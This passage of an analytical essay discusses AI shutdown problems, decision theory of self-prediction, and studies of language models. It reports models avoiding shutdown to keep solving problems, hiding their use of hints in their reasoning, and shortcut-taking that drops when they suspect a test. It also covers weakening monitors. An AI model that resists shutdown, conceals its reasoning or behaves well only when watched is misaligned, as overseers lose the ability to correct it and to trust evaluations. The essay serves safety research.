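Thorstad questions how much the theorem shows, and distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something foul than not, but drops it when asked. This explains why an agent might obey once asked, but not why an agent that foresees the request wouldn't prevent it, just as a dog might learn to eat out of earshot.

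Thornley's own solution is to remove the preference that the theorem depends on. His agent ranks two outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It prefers a productive morning to an unproductive one, but has no preference between stopping at noon and running until evening. This differs from indifference because the agent can still lack a preference after a small bonus is added to one option, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer that option.

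When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares its options separately for each time at which it might stop. It rejects an option that is worse for some of those times and better for none. In the opening example, suppose there is still a small chance of an early stop after the agent pays to disable the switch:

| | If it stops early | If it runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 10 |
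| Pay 1 to disable it | −1 | 9 |

Disabling the switch is worse in both columns, so the agent doesn't do it. Disabling it would make an early stop less likely, but this doesn't affect the choice because the comparison leaves out the probabilities of stopping at each time.

One objection is that the agent's behaviour over several steps depends on how it treats its later choices. Suppose it can run to the end for a payoff of 10 or agree to an early shutdown. It has no preference between the two, so it may agree. It can then pay 1 to cancel the shutdown and run to the end for 9. It has no preference here either, so it may cancel. Both steps are permissible, but together they leave the agent paying to avoid a shutdown and ending up with 9 when it could have had 10.

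Defenders of incomplete preferences can answer with a rule that the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down 10, it can't take 9, so it accepts the shutdown. This moves the agent towards the policy view, since what it may do now depends on its earlier choices. But the rule can also work against the operator. Suppose the agent turned down an arrangement in the morning to stop at noon with its work saved. At noon, the operator tells it to stop at once, with the work unsaved. Both options have the agent running until noon, and the second is worse, so the rule forbids it to stop. The designer would have to exempt shutdown instructions from the rule.

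Thorstad also argues that such solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents less useful. The table above suggests one reason. If a flat battery counts as stopping early, the agent wouldn't pay 1 to charge its battery either, however likely it was to run out.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown, but the tests show little about how the models plan. In what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive test, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and answered further problems 88% to 95% of the time.

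When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by explaining the reason for the shutdown.

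A model might avoid the shutdown because it predicts that it would be unable to finish its remaining problems. It might also do so without considering its future, because it takes "finish the problems" as the more important instruction. The strong effect of wording favours the second explanation for most of these models. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently.

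### How the three views compare

The table below gives the default behaviour of an agent that judges outcomes by its present goal and gets no special reward for shutting down:

| View | Interruption | Change of goal | Self-damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice view, ignoring overrides | Leaves the switch alone, but doesn't protect it or prepare to stop | Neither seeks nor resists it | Doesn't avoid it |
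| Prediction view, including overrides | Disables the switch if the expected loss exceeds the cost | Resists if its altered self would serve the present goal less well | Avoids it |
| Policy view, no examination by operators | Disables the switch if that policy earns more | Resists if that policy earns more | Avoids it |
| Policy view, reliable examination before deployment | Leaves the switch alone wherever the examination reaches | Accepts it wherever the examination reaches | Avoids it |

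## How predictable each treatment makes the agent

An operator who knows that an agent will resist retraining can at least prepare for it. But "predictable" can mean that the agent correctly predicts its own actions, that it does what it announced, or that an outsider can predict what it will do. An agent can have any of these properties without the others.

In the film problem, the naive person says every week that she will save her coupon for the last film, then uses it in week 3. She mispredicts herself and breaks her plan, but an outsider who knew of her present bias could predict in week 1 that she would do this. The sophisticated person uses her coupon in week 1, as she forecast, and the resolute person uses hers in week 4, as she planned. All three have the same preferences, so an outsider who knew only those preferences could not tell whether a given person would go in week 1, 3 or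 4.

The table below assumes that the agent announces its plans honestly.

| View | Does it forecast itself correctly? | Does it do what it announced? | What an outsider needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice view | Only if its later self will choose as it would now, and nothing overrides it | Only under the same conditions | Its preferences at each date, and any overrides |
| Prediction view | Usually, in situations it has often met | Yes, if its forecast is right | Its preferences and its self-model |
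| Policy view | Yes, if it can keep to its policy | Yes, if it can keep to its policy | The policy, including its exceptions |

Knowing a policy doesn't always reveal the next action. The absent-minded driver's best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. Even if he and an onlooker both know this, their best guess about what he will do at a given exit is wrong a third of the time.

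### Self-prediction as a search for a fixed point

An agent's forecast of the weather doesn't change the weather, but its forecast of itself can change what it does. Write B(q) for the probability that the agent will do something if it forecasts that it will do it with probability q. The forecast is accurate only if

B(q) = q

A forecast with this property is a *fixed point*. If the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its forecast, B is the same for every q and there is exactly one fixed point. If B varies with q but never jumps, there is at least one, because B can't be below 0 when q is 0 or above 1 when q is 1, so it must equal q at some value from 0 to 1. If B jumps, it may never equal q.

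Langlois and Everitt construct a problem in which an agent has no accurate forecast of its own best action. From the starting state, action 1 ends the task with a reward of 2, and action 2 ends it with a reward of −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. The discount factor is 0.9. An override replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the agent's policy is to take action 3 with certainty.

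Suppose the agent expects to take action 3 with probability α on later visits, and action 1 otherwise. As long as α is below 1, taking action 3 now is worth

2 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.9α)

This is always more than 2, so the agent should take action 3 every time. But if it forecasts that it will always take action 3, α is 1 and the override applies. Action 3 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and action 1 is better. Whatever the agent forecasts, it has a reason to do something else.

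An agent on the policy view has no best policy here, but it can get close to one. Taking action 3 on 99% of visits is worth about 9.3, and taking it on 99.9% is worth about 9.9, but always taking it is worth −2. The agent could settle for 99.9%, and an outsider who knew this could predict its actions well. The problem arises because the override switches on all at once. If the override became gradually more likely as α approached 1, actions 1 and 3 would be worth the same at some value of α, and the agent could correctly predict that mixture.

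Outsiders have the same difficulty when the agent can see their forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that is 99% accurate about people who haven't seen its predictions. Bob does anything the machine gives a probability below 50% and refuses to do anything it gives 50% or more. If Bob sees the prediction, it can't be accurate, however much the machine knows about him. He would have the same problem if he made the forecast himself. Outsiders can hide an accurate forecast from the agent, but an agent that consults its self-model before acting sees the forecast.

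### An accurate forecast that is hard to hold

In Death in Damascus, exactly one self-forecast is accurate, but the agent may not be able to stay with it. Let p be the probability that the agent goes to Aleppo. Death, who knows p but can't foresee a random choice, goes there with the same probability, so the two cities are worth:

Aleppo: 10(1 − p)

Damascus: 10p

The two are equal only at p = 1/2. If the agent thinks it is 60% likely to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better by 6 to 4, so it decides on Damascus. It then expects Death in Damascus, so it switches to Aleppo, and then back to Damascus. For an agent that deliberates this way, p = 1/2 is an unstable fixed point, because any departure from it sends the agent back and forth between the two cities.

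The agent can do better by changing its mind less abruptly, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation, which multiplies each act's probability by its value divided by the average value of the acts, weighted by probability. If the agent starts at 90% for Aleppo, it values Aleppo at 1 and Damascus at 9, so the average is 1.8. Its new probability for Aleppo is 0.9 × 1 / 1.8 = 0.5. With these payoffs, it reaches 50% in one step from any starting probability except 0% or 100%. If both outcomes were worth 10 more, it would approach 50% gradually, going from 90% to 84%, 77% and 70%.

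Whether a fixed point is stable therefore depends on how the agent searches for it. Even after the search settles, the agent's forecast that it will go to Damascus with probability one half is correct only if the agent chooses at random. If a tie-breaking rule always sends the agent to Damascus, Death will predict this and wait there.

On the policy view, the agent doesn't need to search. If its policy is to go to Aleppo with probability p, it escapes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, which is also the only ratifiable policy. The agent then knows its policy exactly, but nobody can guess its destination correctly more than half the time.

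### Several forecasts that would each come true

An agent can also have more than one accurate forecast to choose from. Suppose the agent in the two-stage job reserves computing time for the second stage according to how likely it thinks it is to finish. If its forecast q is 40% or less, it reserves too little and finishes 20% of the jobs it starts. If q is 60% or more, it reserves enough and finishes 90%. In between, its chance of finishing rises in a straight line. There are three fixed points:

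| Forecast | Value of starting | If the forecast is slightly off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | It returns to 20% |
| 48% | 2.2 | It moves away, to 20% or 90% |
| 90% | 8.5 | It returns to 90% |

If an agent begins with a forecast of 50% and keeps revising it to match what it would do, the forecast rises to 55%, then 72.5%, then 90%. If it begins with 45%, the forecast falls to 37.5% and then 20%, and the agent declines the job. Its pessimism is correct, unlike that of Self-AIXI, which declined jobs because of a false belief about what it would do after starting. If someone made this agent start a few jobs without changing its forecast, the results would confirm it.

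The agent can't use accuracy to choose between the 20% and 90% forecasts, because either one comes true if the agent adopts it. On the prediction view, the forecast it settles on depends on its first guess, a run of luck early in its record, or a forecast that someone else gives it. An agent on the policy view can compare whole plans and adopt one that includes reserving enough time, which makes the 90% forecast true. An agent on the choice view also does well here, because it assumes it will finish and so reserves enough time. It expects 10 and gets 8.5 on average, so its forecast is slightly too high, but it earns far more than the agent whose pessimistic forecast is exactly right.

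Two copies of the agent with the same goals, abilities and code could behave in opposite ways if one began with a forecast of 45% and the other with 50%, so operators who had tested one copy could be badly wrong about the other. Evaluators could also change the result by announcing it. If they told the agent that it finishes 45% of such jobs, and it believed them, it would end up at 20%, but if they said 50%, it would end up at 90%. It would be safer for the operators to reserve the computing time themselves, so that the agent's forecast no longer affects whether it finishes.

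When there are several agents, their forecasts also have to be consistent with each other, because each agent predicts others that are predicting it. The twins that Meulemans and colleagues describe could forecast each other correctly whether both cooperated or both defected, so an outsider would again need to know their initial beliefs to predict which they would do.

### Do language models predict themselves better than others can?

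*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests self-knowledge by checking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can predict it. Binder and colleagues described a prompt to a model and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether it would be an even number or favour the more wealth-seeking option. They then gave the model the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. The models had to make their predictions without writing out their reasoning.

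Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was generally stronger. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its self-predictions changed to match. But the models were poor at predicting properties of long outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

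Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the 17 points. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training may differ in ways that favour self-prediction without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves, but predicted themselves no better than they predicted those similar models.

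*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned from claims about its own behaviour and, separately, from claims about the other's. Training made each model much better at predicting itself, but the other model learned to predict it just as well. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped an outside predictor more than explanations from models of a different family that had given the same answers.

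This dispute concerns where a model's knowledge of itself comes from. For someone deciding whether to trust an agent's forecast, it matters more how accurate the forecast is compared with others they could get. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on twelve models and nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as bias, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model did something under various conditions, for example how often it abandoned a correct answer in each school subject when a user pushed back. They then checked how well different forecasts tracked those rates, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect:

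| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its own record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
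| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The best forecast of a model's behaviour used observations of other models and no answers from the model itself. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, though the data don't rule out a modest improvement.

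Watching other models helps predict a model's behaviour only for tendencies that models share. On one agentic evaluation, where models behaved very differently, the correlation for other models' average behaviour fell to −0.09. Self-forecasts made with the exact questions reached only 0.11, but the task was harder than in the simpler evaluations because the model saw only the opening of a long interaction.

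Blandfort and Pawar also ran into a fixed-point problem in practice. They fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, which improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour. As a result, each model's self-predictions partly described how it had behaved before fine-tuning. One could measure the new behaviour and train again, but nothing guarantees that repeating this would reach a fixed point.

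### Trained tendencies and announced plans

Models do better at reporting some tendencies that researchers have deliberately trained into them. For example, models trained to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure, according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more precise test, in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the models' choices. Untrained models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so common sense about what people prefer can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier answers, because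 those answers weren't in the conversation. But training may have given the models both the preferences and a stored fact about them, which they could report without observing how they decide.

This is compatible with the poor results in *Strangers to Themselves*. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report something it computes while answering a single prompt, such as whether its answer would be even. But no single computation contains how often the model does something across many situations.

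None of these experiments tests whether an agent carries out a multi-step plan it has announced. A good test would need the kind of control that Blandfort and Pawar used. Researchers could record an agent's plan, run the job several times, and compare the agent's actions with both its own plan and one that another model wrote for the same job. If both plans match the actions equally well, the researchers have learned from the agent's plan only what any competent agent would do.

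Announcing a plan may also help bring it about, because many language-model agents keep their plans in text that they read before each later step. If those steps reliably follow the text, the agent behaves much like one on the policy view; otherwise, the written plan is only another forecast. Models' written reasoning can omit information they used, which is a reason for caution about relying on their written plans. When researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

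### When a model suspects a test

Outsiders predict how language models will behave mostly from tests, which works only if the models behave the same way outside them. A model may recognise that it is being tested, though this doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos 5.2, it therefore looked for cases in which recognising a test did change what the model did. Monitoring a model at work provides another check, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before release, that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

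cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

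Reading a model's reasoning won't catch every case of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found that its rates in the earlier Mythos 5 were "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different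 from leaving it to guess.

Still, a forecast based on test results could be far off. Suppose a model takes shortcuts 7% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and it believes this in 90% of tests but only 10% of real jobs. It would then take shortcuts in 9.7% of tests and 31.3% of real jobs.

Such a model could forecast itself perfectly and always follow its policy, but the policy would contain an exception that testers rarely see. In the constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks for consistent behaviour whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. When a model falls short of this, testers can correct their forecasts only if they know how its behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and how often it suspects one during real work.
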